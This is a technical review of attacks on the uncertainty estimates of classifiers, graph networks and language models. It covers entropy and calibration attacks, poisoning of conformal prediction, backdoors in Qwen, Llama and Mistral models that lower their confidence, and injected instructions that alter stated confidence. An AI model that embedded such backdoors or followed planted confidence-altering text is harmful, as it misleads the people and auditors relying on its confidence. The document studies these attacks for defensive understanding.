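Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attacked a very small variational network, with two hidden layers of ten units each, trained on MNIST digits. Before the attack, the network gave low entropy to digits and high entropy to notMNIST letters, as it should. The researchers tried to raise the entropy of digits by moving the network's predictions towards equal probabilities for all ten classes, and to lower the entropy of letters. They didn't require the predicted label to stay the same.

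An L2 budget of 0.5 was enough to raise the digits' entropy so much that entropy became almost useless for telling letters from digits. Attacking the letters instead with the same budget also nearly erased the gap. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, this budget would change each pixel by about 4.6 brightness steps (own calculation). Lowering the letters' entropy was harder than raising the digits', which fits the earlier finding that lowering confidence is easier than raising it.

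Arce and colleagues also tested a filter that kept only the predictions with the lowest entropy from an equal mix of digits and letters. Before the attack, the filter kept mostly digits and accuracy was high. The attack sharply reduced accuracy at every cutoff.

### What better inference would fix

An approximate posterior could be easy to attack because the approximation is poor, or because the networks that fit the training data share the same weaknesses. In the second case, an exact posterior would fail too. Feng and colleagues came closest to separating these causes by comparing three approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that approaches the exact posterior as it runs longer.

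The researchers mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar pictures and perturbed only the unfamiliar ones, using 40 gradient steps to lower the model's uncertainty about them. They then rejected increasing shares of the pictures, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. Rejecting pictures in random order gives a score of 50.

Feng and colleagues give 12.5 as the lowest possible score, but this is correct only if accuracy falls linearly as the system rejects familiar pictures. If the system has rejected a share $r$ of the pictures, all of them familiar, accuracy on the rest is at most $(0.5 - r)/(1 - r)$. For a network that is always right on familiar pictures, averaging this gives a minimum score of about 15.3, and the same reasoning gives a maximum of about 84.7 (own derivation).

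| Inference method | Digits, before | Digits, after | Clothing, before | Clothing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9 | 47.2 | 77.6 | 45.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9 | 20.0 | 77.1 | 21.4 |
| Variational, over weights | 83.9 | 18.0 | 75.3 | 16.8 |
| Variational, over functions | 84.1 | 15.5 | 76.8 | 15.2 |

In the digit columns, MNIST was the familiar data and pictures of clothing were unfamiliar. The clothing columns reversed these roles. Before the attack, all four methods did about equally well on each dataset. After it, the three approximations assigned higher certainty to almost every unfamiliar picture than to the familiar ones, while HMC was only slightly worse than random.

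Better inference could plausibly fix part of the failure, namely the gap between HMC and the other methods. That gap may arise because the approximations produce networks that are too similar, so a perturbation that fools a few of them fools the rest. HMC was also the most resistant method when Feng and colleagues changed the labels of familiar pictures and lowered their uncertainty. On digits, it scored 60 in that test, compared with 18 to 27 for the approximations.

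HMC also fell, from 84 to 47, which suggests that much of the failure would remain with an exact posterior. A filter that does no better than chance is useless to a clinic, even if another filter does worse. The perturbations were large, though. For images tested on the digit network, the budget was 0.3, or about 77 brightness steps, which is easy to see.

The size of HMC's lead is also uncertain, because a stronger attack might narrow it. The attack used only ten sampled networks at each step, which may have been too few for HMC if its samples vary more. In the same study's CIFAR-10 experiments, a one-step attack left the three approximations with scores between 73 and 78, while a 40-step attack lowered all three to about 15.

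Arce and colleagues studied a model whose posterior has an exact formula, a linear regression with known noise. It predicts a quantity instead of a class, but it shows what exact inference can and cannot prevent. The variance of a prediction for input $x$ is

$$\text{Var}(y \mid x) = \sigma^2 + x^\top \Lambda_n^{-1} x$$

The first term is the noise in the data, which an attacker cannot change by altering the input. The second is the epistemic part. It shrinks as training data accumulate, because the matrix $\Lambda_n$ grows, and it increases as $x$ moves away from the region the data cover.

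In an example from Arce and colleagues, the attacker wanted to quadruple the variance. With about 700 training points and two independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, the attacker would have to move an input about 46 standard deviations from the centre (own calculation). The researchers expected such attacks to fail and tried again with ten data points. The attack then raised the variance but still couldn't reach its target for an input that lay among the training data.

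They also found an exception for large datasets. When the two inputs were almost perfectly correlated, the data covered only a narrow strip, and an attacker could raise the variance by moving off it. However, the formula gives a rise of at most about 7% in their example (own calculation).

So an exact posterior can make it hard to create false uncertainty where data are plentiful, provided the model is right. It offers less protection against disguising an unfamiliar input, because the attacker can move the input towards the data, where the formula correctly gives low uncertainty. In the linear model, that takes a large and visible change, but in a neural network, a small change in the pixels can greatly change the features that the network uses. Exact averaging does not help if nearly all the networks that fit the data respond to that change in the same way.

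Feng and colleagues could not determine how this applies to large networks. HMC is practical only for models with up to a few hundred thousand parameters, and their CIFAR-10 tests, which used a larger network, did not include it.

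## Experiments on graph networks and language models

An attacker can change a pixel by any amount, so when a step flipped an image's label, ACE could halve the step and try again. Attacks on text and graphs have to make whole edits, such as adding a word to a sentence or a payment to a bank's records, and a single edit can flip the label. Researchers have still lowered confidence on graph networks without changing the predicted labels. The evidence on language models is weaker because most of the attacks also change some of the answers.

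### Edits with a minimum size

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as bank accounts joined by payments. A graph neural network can classify each node, for example as "fraudulent" or "legitimate". In each layer, it combines a node's features with those of its neighbours, so after two layers the prediction also depends on the neighbours' neighbours.

For graphs, the perturbation budget is a number of edits, and the effect of each edit depends on how many edges the node already has. If a network averages over neighbours, a node's fifth neighbour gets a fifth of the weight, while a 401st changes almost nothing.

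Gradients still help the attacker choose which edges to change. The network stores the edges as a table of ones and zeros, and the attacker can calculate how a small change to an entry would affect the output. However, adding an edge changes the entry from 0 to 1, which is not a small change, so the calculation only roughly predicts the edit's effect.

*The Confidence Trap*, by Dang and colleagues, describes how a fraudster could use such an attack. Payments to trusted accounts would make the network more confident in a wrong "legitimate" label. Payments to a mixture of honest and fraudulent accounts would lower its confidence in a correct "fraudulent" label, perhaps from 99% to 60%. The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the model and can change only the edges attached to the target node. Their attack can remove edges as well as add them, whereas a real account holder can make new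 payments but usually can't erase old ones.

### Why the image attack failed

The researchers first combined the losses from the image attacks with the Fast Gradient Attack, which repeatedly makes the single edit with the largest gradient. This successfully raised confidence, to almost 1 on many nodes. Attempts to lower confidence often failed before the first edit, mainly on nodes that started at about 0.55.

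The underconfidence loss is the gap in probability between the top class and the runner-up. Suppose a node's probabilities are 0.55 for the top class, 0.35 for the runner-up and 0.02 for each of the other five classes. Moving a little probability from the top class to the runner-up closes the gap twice as fast as moving it to one of the other five, so the attacker prefers edits that favour the runner-up. If an edit moves 0.11 to the runner-up, the runner-up becomes the predicted class and the attack has to stop.

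The replacement loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a uniform output. In this example, it instead falls about seven times as fast when probability moves to one of the five small classes as when the same amount moves to the runner-up (own calculation). The attack therefore lowers confidence while adding less probability to the runner-up, the class most likely to overtake the predicted one.

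### The Unified Graph Calibration Attack

Dang and colleagues built their full attack around this loss. It repeats four steps:

1. Check the target node's label. If the label is unchanged, use the KL loss to lower confidence, or one minus the confidence to raise it. If the label has flipped, switch to a loss that rewards restoring it.
2. Score every possible edit to the node's edges by its estimated effect on the loss.
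3. Multiply each score by the estimated margin between the top class and the runner-up after the edit. If an edit would probably flip the label, this margin is negative, so the edit drops down the ranking.
4. Make each of the best five edits on a separate copy of the graph, then continue from the five most promising copies. This is called beam search.

The attack stops after at most five rounds and picks the most successful graph. Beam search helps because a greedy attack follows only one sequence of edits, and the edit that looks best at one step can leave no useful edits to make later.

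On Cora, a citation network of scientific papers, the original loss left a recalibrated model with an ECE of 0.048. The KL loss raised this to 0.073 and the re-ranking to 0.079. Adding the restoring loss lowered it to 0.071, and beam search then raised it to 0.089. On PubMed, another citation network, ECE stayed at about 0.074 until beam search raised it to 0.135.

The attack checks only the target node's label. Because neighbours share information, an edit could also change the labels of nearby nodes, and a bank that monitored accuracy across all accounts might notice.

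The paper is also unclear about how the attack decides that a label has flipped. In the text, the attack compares the current label with the original prediction, but in the printed formula it compares the current label with the true label. Following the formula would push the network towards the right answer on nodes it already misclassifies.

### Results by dataset and calibration method

The target was a graph convolutional network, a standard type of graph neural network, which the researchers recalibrated before each attack. Unlike temperature scaling, vector scaling adjusts each class separately, and matrix scaling also mixes scores between classes. The other two methods in the table use the graph. CaGCN passes confidence information between neighbours, and DCGC changes the edge weights.

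Each cell gives the ECE without an attack, after the underconfidence attack and after the overconfidence attack.

| Calibration method | Cora | CoraML | PubMed | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.045 / 0.089 / 0.070 | 0.016 / 0.069 / 0.033 | 0.055 / 0.135 / 0.062 | 0.047 / 0.100 / 0.041 |
| Vector scaling | 0.029 / 0.091 / 0.057 | 0.016 / 0.059 / 0.031 | 0.042 / 0.145 / 0.075 | 0.040 / 0.082 / 0.064 |
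| Matrix scaling | 0.052 / 0.073 / 0.066 | 0.023 / 0.049 / 0.040 | 0.010 / 0.135 / 0.042 | 0.032 / 0.086 / 0.031 |
| CaGCN | 0.019 / 0.108 / 0.053 | 0.019 / 0.095 / 0.033 | 0.130 / 0.152 / 0.088 | 0.034 / 0.113 / 0.061 |
| DCGC | 0.047 / 0.028 / 0.041 | 0.018 / 0.030 / 0.018 | 0.055 / 0.065 / 0.045 | 0.054 / 0.058 / 0.039 |

The underconfidence attack raised the average ECE from 0.038 to 0.099 across the first four methods, but only from 0.044 to 0.046 with DCGC (own calculations). DCGC's ECE also levelled off when the researchers allowed up to twice as many edits as an average node has neighbours. They recommend methods of this kind. However, they measured only calibration error, so the attack may still have disrupted DCGC's ranking of nodes by confidence.

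Under the overconfidence attack, ECE rose in only 13 of the 20 cases and fell in six, probably because some networks were underconfident to begin with. The researchers nevertheless call the attack consistently effective.

These ECE values look too small given another of the paper's experiments, in which the full underconfidence attack succeeded on all 100 nodes and lowered confidence by 0.36 on average. If a well-calibrated network's confidence fell by 0.36 on every node while its accuracy stayed the same, its ECE would be about 0.36. The largest ECE in the paper's underconfidence results is 0.162.

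The 100 nodes may have been unusually easy to attack, or the results may use class-wise ECE, the version in the paper's proof. Class-wise ECE compares the probability given to each class with how often that class occurs. If there are $K$ equally common classes and an attack makes every output uniform, each class gets a probability of $1/K$ and occurs $1/K$ of the time. Class-wise ECE is then zero, even if the network labels 90% of nodes correctly (own derivation). If the researchers used this metric, their results understate the damage.

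The same 100-node experiment included a much simpler attack that changed each node's edges at random. It lowered confidence by 0.24, about two thirds as much as the full attack, and took 2 seconds instead of 10. An attacker without access to the model's gradients could therefore still lower confidence substantially. The Fast Gradient Attack lowered confidence by 0.29 but succeeded on only 76 nodes.

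### Accuracy and the number of classes

*The Confidence Trap* also contains a theorem about an ideal attacker who can set every confidence to its minimum or maximum. The researchers conclude that more accurate networks are more vulnerable to both underconfidence and overconfidence attacks, and that tasks with more classes are more vulnerable too.

For underconfidence, this agrees with the ideal maximum for ordinary ECE, $q - 1/K$, which rises with both accuracy and the number of classes. The formula is right for ordinary ECE, but its proof has a gap. The proof starts from class-wise ECE, for which the formula is wrong, and then uses the network's accuracy where the definition calls for the frequency of each class.

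The number of classes also matters less than the theorem suggests. At 85% accuracy, the maximum is 0.52 with three classes, 0.71 with seven and 0.83 with 40 (own calculation). Adding more classes cannot raise it above 0.85.

The conclusion is wrong for overconfidence because it relies on the paper's incorrect formula. With seven classes and 90% accuracy, that formula gives a maximum ECE of 0.79. The correct maximum is $1 - q$, which is 0.10 at that accuracy for any number of classes and falls as accuracy rises. None of the overconfidence attacks in the table produced an ECE above 0.088, even though the researchers report pushing confidence almost to 1.

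The underconfidence experiments do not show the predicted effect of more classes either. Averaged over nine calibration methods, the ECE after the attack was 0.135 on PubMed, which has three classes, and 0.019 on a larger citation network with 40 classes (own calculation). On a network of Reddit posts with 41 classes, it was at most about 0.012. These results don't refute a theorem about an attacker with unlimited power. Reddit nodes have hundreds of neighbours on average, so five edits may have had little effect. If the researchers used class-wise ECE, it would also tend to give smaller values when there are many classes.

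### Two kinds of confidence in language models

A language model generates text one token at a time, using a softmax to give every possible next token a probability. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the probability it gave that token is a confidence score like an image classifier's.

Researchers can also ask the model to state how sure it is, for example "B, 80%", which they call verbal confidence. This method is popular because many companies don't let users see token probabilities. But the "80%" is generated text, and no formula ties it to the probability of "B". The stated number can fall to zero without the answer changing, or stay at 95% when the answer does change.

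*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) compared the stated confidence of Llama-3-8B, a small downloadable model, with the confidence computed from its token probabilities. In one test, typing errors lowered the average stated confidence from 43% to 20%, while the computed confidence rose from 92% to 96%. Correlations between the two scores were mostly close to zero even before the attacks. These pre-attack correlations are hard to interpret because they varied widely between attacks on the same dataset, although the unaltered questions should have been the same.

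### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 most thoroughly and ran fewer attacks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models are now at least two years old. The questions came from medical entrance exams, a set of true-or-false puzzles, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The researchers obtained confidence scores in four ways: asking directly, asking after step-by-step reasoning, asking separately for each step of the reasoning, and averaging over three sampled answers.

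The attacks were designed only to lower confidence. They replaced words with synonyms, introduced typing errors, or substituted, swapped and removed words. After each change, the attacker checked the stated confidence and kept the change if it had fallen. A separate program rejected any text it scored as less than 80% similar to the original.

| Attack on the question | Model | Average fall in confidence (points) | Questions where confidence fell | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
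|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 5.8 | 29% | 22% | 35% |
| Substituting, swapping and removing words | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 | 43% | 42% | 74% |
| Substituting, swapping and removing words | Llama-3-70B | 4.7 | 33% | 27% | 62% |
| Substituting, swapping and removing words | GPT-4o | 6.6 | 47% | 25% | 58% |
| Character changes and similar words | Llama-3-70B | 4.2 | 27% | 13% | 30% |
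| Character changes and similar words | GPT-4o | 4.8 | 38% | 13% | 33% |

The average falls are small because more than half of the questions were unaffected. On the two smaller models, the questions that did lose confidence lost about 18 points on average. Asking for a confidence at each step made the models more vulnerable. On the true-or-false puzzles, substituting, swapping and removing words lowered GPT-3.5's confidence from 85.5% to 66.9% with this method, but only from 96.1% to 95.1% when the researchers asked for its confidence directly.

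The attacks changed so many answers that most of these results do not show a label-preserving attack. Some of the changed answers may be reasonable, because removing a word can change the question's meaning, and a similarity score of 80% does not rule this out.

On GPT-4o, expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 16 of 24 comparisons, but here too the attacks had changed the answers as well as the confidence. On Llama-3-70B, ECE fell in several tests, in one case from 0.300 to 0.187, probably because the model had been overconfident before the attacks.

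Obadinma and Zhu also searched for phrases that would lower a model's confidence on many questions when added to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Disjointed strings of words, drawn mostly from a list of terms about uncertainty, lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by 10 points on average and by up to 29.5, but they changed 56% of its right answers. Natural-sounding sentences worked better on GPT-3.5, lowering its confidence by 6.7 points on average and changing only 6.5% of its right answers, though they also changed 26% of its wrong ones.

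### When the answer has to stay the same

In a separate experiment, Obadinma and Zhu rejected any edit that changed the model's answer. The attack that substitutes, swaps and removes words still lowered stated confidence by 9.2 points on Llama-3-8B and 5.0 on GPT-3.5. Without the restriction, the falls were 10.2 and 5.1 points (own calculation), so the attack did not depend on changing answers. Confidence fell on just under 40% of the questions, and the average fall on those questions was 26 points for Llama-3-8B and 11 for GPT-3.5. Much of the effect on GPT-3.5 came from asking for a confidence at each step. With the other three ways of asking, the model's confidence fell by an average of 2.1 points (own calculation).

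Another of their analyses seems to contradict this. When the original attacks happened to leave an answer unchanged, confidence usually fell less than average, and sometimes hardly at all. But those attacks stopped as soon as the answer changed, so the remaining questions were partly the ones on which the edits had little effect. The experiment that rejected answer changes is better evidence, because the attacker could keep searching for an edit that lowered only confidence.

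### Confidence that barely responds to the question

To test whether the small average falls meant that stated confidence was robust, Obadinma and Zhu removed words from each question, starting with the most important. Even with most of the question gone, average confidence changed by less than 15 points, while the answers changed more and more often. Confidence that stays high with so little of the question left is hard to attack, but it also gives the user very little information.

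The models' stated confidence was similar for the original movie reviews and for versions that other researchers had altered to cause mistakes. The alterations lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 100% to about 86%, but its stated confidence fell by less than 5 points.

Direct instructions had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a request for a low confidence score to the question, GPT-3.5's confidence after step-by-step reasoning fell from about 92% to 43.5%. The request changed 7% of its right answers and 32% of its wrong ones. Putting the same request in the system prompt lowered confidence by 21 points and changed fewer than 2% of its right answers. This is closer to a label-preserving attack than most of the optimised edits, and it requires no search.

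Instructions could also raise confidence. When GPT-3.5 rated each step of its reasoning, adding a statement of complete confidence to the question raised its average confidence from about 69% to 97%, though 16% of its correct answers changed. Obadinma and Zhu did not develop an optimised overconfidence attack, because the models' stated confidence was already too high to raise much.

Users have no reason to sabotage their own questions, so an attacker must alter some other part of the model's input. The researchers describe a lawyer who uses a language model to search old cases and reads only those that the model marks as relevant with high confidence. An attacker who can edit the database could lower the model's confidence on relevant cases so that the lawyer never sees them. Inserting a plain request for low confidence into the text would work only if nobody noticed it.

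### Entropy over sampled answers

A third approach is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers that have the same meaning. According to *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If the groups have estimated probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, semantic entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$.

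Suppose a model answers "Paris" in nine of ten samples and "Lyon" in one. Using the shares of answers as probabilities, semantic entropy is 0.33. If an attacker changed the split to four, two, two, one and one, with "Paris" still the most common answer, entropy would rise to 1.47. In an overconfidence attack, the attacker would try to make the model give the same wrong answer in all ten samples, which would lower entropy to zero (own example).

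An uncertainty measure sometimes carries little useful information for an attacker to destroy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA using five samples per question. Average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. Entropy distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. The questions target common misconceptions, and a model that has learned one may repeat it consistently, which would give its wrong answers low entropy.

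As of December 2026, there appears to be no published label-preserving attack on semantic entropy, although some backdoor attacks, which require corrupting the model itself, may be related. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* provides the strongest test-time evidence for related models because its attacks left every token of the written answer unchanged. However, these attacks altered images and did not target semantic entropy.

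*Chatter Attack* (2026) raises a reasoning language model's uncertainty in order to waste computation. Normally, the model becomes more certain as it approaches its final answer. The attack counters this by making the probabilities of possible next tokens more even, which raises token entropy. It is not label-preserving, because it deliberately steers the model away from its normal response. Higher token entropy also does not necessarily raise semantic entropy, because a model can be unsure how to phrase an answer while being sure of its meaning.

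An attacker who used trial and error on semantic entropy would also need more computation. Each trial would need a fresh set of samples, so testing 100 edits with ten samples each would mean generating 1,000 answers and grouping them by meaning. Random variation between samples would make small improvements hard to detect.

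## Experiments on corrupted training and dishonest model owners

An attacker who alters inputs must alter each one, but someone who contributes training data, supplies a finished model or owns the model can corrupt its confidence once, before anyone relies on it. Researchers have shown that all three can do this with little or no loss of accuracy. The most thoroughly documented case is an owner who trains a model to produce low-confidence predictions for a chosen group of people.

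### Poisoned data around one unfamiliar input

*Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who can tamper with training data. The attacker picks one out-of-distribution input that the model would normally reject because its confidence is low, then uses poisoned examples to create a region of falsely high confidence around that input, so the model accepts it.

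The poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. The attack also leaves the model's overall performance intact. The researchers tested it on several image datasets and on a detector of COVID-19 misinformation, and concluded that leading uncertainty estimation methods could be extremely vulnerable.

Zeng and colleagues' test-time attacks disguised the unfamiliar pictures themselves. Poisoning doesn't require changing the target, which helps an attacker who can't edit it, for example because the system takes its own photographs. But the attacker has to know the target before training starts.

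### Shrinking a prediction set

Some systems express uncertainty by listing every label that remains plausible. Conformal prediction builds such a list, called a prediction set, in three steps:

1. Give each possible label a score that is high when the label fits the input badly, such as one minus its softmax probability.
2. Compute the scores of the correct labels on separate calibration data, and find the threshold that 90% of them fall below.
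3. For a new input, list every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration data, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. A doctor might accept a set that contains only "mole" but examine the patient if it also contains "melanoma". An attacker who removes "melanoma" from that set has carried out an overconfidence attack.

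*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that requires no access to the victim's model or training data. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and computes how its weights would have to change to remove unwanted labels from the target's prediction set. The attacker then alters some training images, by up to 16/255 per pixel, so that training on them pushes the weights in that direction. The objective includes a term that keeps the target's predicted label correct.

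On CIFAR-10, poisoning 2% of the training data reduced the average set size for the targeted images by 48%, from 2.0 labels to about 1.04. With a different scoring method, the average fell by 54%, from 2.84 labels to about 1.31 (the final sizes are own calculations). Most predicted labels stayed the same, and coverage, the share of sets containing the correct label, barely changed. Coverage is averaged over all inputs, so errors on a handful of targets hardly affect it. If an attack removed the correct label from the sets of ten images in a test of 10,000, coverage would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

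Adding random noise to the same share of images also shrank the sets, by less than 32%. Poisoning may not explain all of the 48% reduction. If the researchers chose targets with unusually large sets, retraining the network would tend to shrink those sets anyway.

Three existing defences against poisoning helped only partly, lowering the reduction from 46% to between 34% and 39% with the first scoring method. Li and colleagues also ran underconfidence attacks, which enlarged the sets for targeted images on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

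An attacker can also leave the network unchanged and poison only the calibration data, as *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) describes. This moves the threshold for every input but cannot change any predicted label. Altering $k$ of $n$ calibration examples can move the threshold past at most $k$ clean scores, so coverage falls by at most about $k/n$, or from 90% to 88% if the attacker alters 20 of 1,000 examples (own derivation).

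Besides lowering coverage, poisoning can make a prediction set unreliable by adding classes to it. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) calls a set "coverage reliable" if an attacker cannot remove a class from it, and "size reliable" if an attacker cannot add one. A clinic needs size reliability as well as coverage reliability, because an added class can cause a needless referral.

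### Backdoors that make a system abstain

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model during training. The model works normally unless an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the test inputs don't contain the trigger.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, aimed backdoors at certifiers. A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input would alter the network's label:

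$$C_f(x) = 1 \text{ only if } f(x') = f(x) \text{ for every } x' \text{ within the allowed distance of } x$$

If the certifier can't prove this, the system abstains and uses a fallback, such as a human operator. An attacker can train the network so that inputs containing the trigger lie close to a decision boundary, which causes abstention without changing the label.

The researchers considered two kinds of access. In the direct attack, the attacker trains the model and sells or gives it to the victim. In the indirect attack, the victim trains the model and the attacker only adds examples to the training data. Both attacks worked with 1% poisoned data. The share of predictions that the certifier could prove robust fell by up to 95 percentage points. Existing backdoor defences, adapted to these attacks, had little or no effect.

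These results concern certificates rather than softmax confidence. A sound certifier never issues a false certificate, so the attacker can make the system abstain too often but cannot make it accept an input it should reject, a protection that softmax confidence lacks.

*HaS-Nets* (2020) uses the potentially misleading term "low-confidence backdoor" for a backdoor that changes the label to one the attacker wants, but with modest confidence, so that defences are less likely to notice. The attack lowers accuracy on inputs containing the trigger.

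### A backdoor in language models

In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor that lowers a language model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions. (Qingcheng Zeng led this study, and Huimin Zeng led the poisoning study.) The attacker downloads a model, fine-tunes it and passes it on, without needing to know how it was originally trained.

The researchers used 2,000 questions and put a trigger in half of them. The triggers were a fixed piece of text, a small rewording or a change of style. They trained the model to minimise

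$$\lambda \cdot \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p) - \ln p_y$$

where $p$ is the model's probability distribution over the answer options, $U$ gives every option the same probability, and $y$ is the model's original answer. The first term applies only to questions with the trigger and makes the probabilities more equal. The second keeps the original answer on top.

If both terms apply to a triggered question with $K$ options, the loss is smallest when the original answer has probability $(1 + \lambda/K)/(1 + \lambda)$ and the other options share the rest equally (own derivation). With six options, this probability is 0.58 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.25 for $\lambda = 9$, and the original answer remains the most likely in both cases.

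With the fixed-text trigger, the attack succeeded on 100% of questions for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. These are open models from 2024 or earlier. The researchers report about the same accuracy on clean questions as before.

The success rates make the attacks look stronger than they are, because any rise in uncertainty counts as a success, however small. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy and by the size of a conformal prediction set, and reported the lower of the two success rates. An attack can succeed on both measures even if it changes the model's answer. The researchers used accuracy to check for changed answers, but accuracy can stay level when some right answers become wrong and as many wrong ones become right.

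Mistral's success rate fell to 57.2% on medical questions, which the fine-tuning data did not include. Random changes would raise entropy on about half of all questions, so this result is weak evidence that the backdoor worked on the medical ones. The other three models still had high success rates on the medical questions, and rates of 100% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Mistral's rate with that prompt was 76.8%.

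Removing the backdoor was difficult. Fine-tuning Mistral on another 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%, and deleting words that looked out of place left it at 98%. Setting the smallest 20% of the weights to zero lowered it to 76.8%.

The study covers only multiple-choice questions. Zeng, Jin and colleagues consider free text much harder to attack in this way, partly because its uncertainty has no agreed measure and partly because varied answers can be a sign of creativity.

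### An owner who wants the model to be unsure

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a lender could avoid a certain group of borrowers without the legal risk of refusing them openly. The lender trains its model to have low confidence in its predictions for applicants from that group, then uses this uncertainty to justify abstaining from a decision. The applicants face long reviews or demanding requirements that may drive them away, and regulators see few refusals.

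The researchers call this attack Mirage. Belonging to the group is enough to lower the model's confidence, so nobody has to alter an input or add a trigger. The model still correctly predicts who will repay, which keeps it useful to the lender and lets it pass an accuracy audit.

The owner first trains and calibrates an ordinary model, then fine-tunes it with a different loss for each part of the data:

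$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = \begin{cases} -\ln f(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ is outside the targeted group} \\ \text{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, t(\cdot \mid x, y)\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the targeted group} \end{cases}$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class. The first line is the usual training loss. The second line pulls the model's output towards a target distribution $t$, which is almost uniform but favours the true class:

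$$t(\ell \mid x, y) = \begin{cases} \beta + \dfrac{1 - \beta}{K} & \text{if } \ell = y \\[2mm] \dfrac{1 - \beta}{K} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The owner chooses $\beta$ between 0 and 1 ($\varepsilon$ in the original paper). For a two-class loan model with $\beta = 0.2$, the target probability is 0.6 for the true class and 0.4 for the other. The language-model backdoor has the same optimum if $\beta = 1/(1 + \lambda)$ and the model's original answer is correct (own derivation).

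$\beta$ has to be above zero because at zero all classes tie, and the labels in the targeted group become close to random. In the experiments, setting it to zero cut accuracy on one group of images from 92% to 6%. At 0.8, the labels were preserved, but the group's confidence was so close to that of other groups that the owner would have struggled to single it out. Values between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well.

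### The theorem behind Mirage

Rabanser and colleagues also prove that an owner can change confidence in one region without affecting the model anywhere else. Take any feed-forward network and any box-shaped region of inputs, such as applicants aged 18 to 35 with credit scores between 300 and 600. One can add neurons to the network so that its raw scores become

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) + c & \text{inside the box} \\ f(x) & \text{outside it} \end{cases}$$

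where $c$ is any list of non-negative constants, one for each class.

The proof builds the neurons explicitly. For each feature, one group of neurons gives a positive output when the feature is above its lower limit, and another does when the feature is below its upper limit. Another neuron responds only when both outputs are high enough. Other neurons carry this signal to the last layer, where the network multiplies it by the constants in $c$ and adds the result to the raw scores.

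The statement is slightly too strong. The output of such a network changes continuously, so it can't jump by $c$ at the edge of the box. The change has to build up across a strip, which the owner can make as thin as they like (own observation).

A more important limitation is that the theorem guarantees accuracy outside the box but not inside it. Suppose a two-class model labels everyone in the box "will repay", with margins between 2 and 4. Adding 1.9 to the raw score for "will default" reduces the margins to between 0.1 and 2.1, which correspond to confidences from 0.52 to 0.89. Adding 2.5 would flip some labels and leave others with confidences as high as 0.82 (own calculation). A single constant therefore can't give everyone in the box the same low confidence. Rabanser and colleagues note that finer control takes more neurons, which is why Mirage uses training instead.

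The theorem still matters for auditors. A lender could prove that it ran its model correctly on every application, but the proof would not reveal the attack, because the false uncertainty is in the model's weights.

### What Mirage did in experiments

The researchers tested Mirage on one synthetic dataset, two image datasets and two tabular datasets of personal data. The last column gives the confidence that the target distribution assigns to the true class, as calculated for this report.

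| Dataset | What the model predicts | Targeted group | Share of data | Target confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | One of 3 classes of points | A rectangle inside one class | 5.3% | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | One of 20 broad categories | Willow trees | 1.0% | 0.19 |
| UTKFace | One of 12 age bands | White men | 22.9% | 0.22 |
| Credit | Whether a loan is repaid | Under 35, credit score below 600, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 0.60 |
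| Adult | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 0.55 |

The next table gives results before and after the attack. The overlap compares the targeted group's confidences with everyone else's after the attack. A value near 0 means that a cutoff can separate the two almost completely.

| Dataset | Accuracy overall | Accuracy in the group | ECE | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
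| Synthetic | 97.62% → 97.58% | 100% → 100% | 0.033 → 0.091 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.98% → 83.92% | 91.98% → 92.15% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.05 |
| UTKFace | 56.91% → 56.98% | 61.68% → 61.75% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.11 |
| Credit | 91.71% → 91.78% | 93.61% → 93.73% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.12 |
| Adult | 85.02% → 84.93% | 76.32% → 76.25% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.19 |

Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points overall and by less than 0.2 points within the targeted groups, so an auditor who compared accuracy between groups would also miss the attack. Because the overlaps are small, a lender could abstain on most of the group while turning away relatively few other people.

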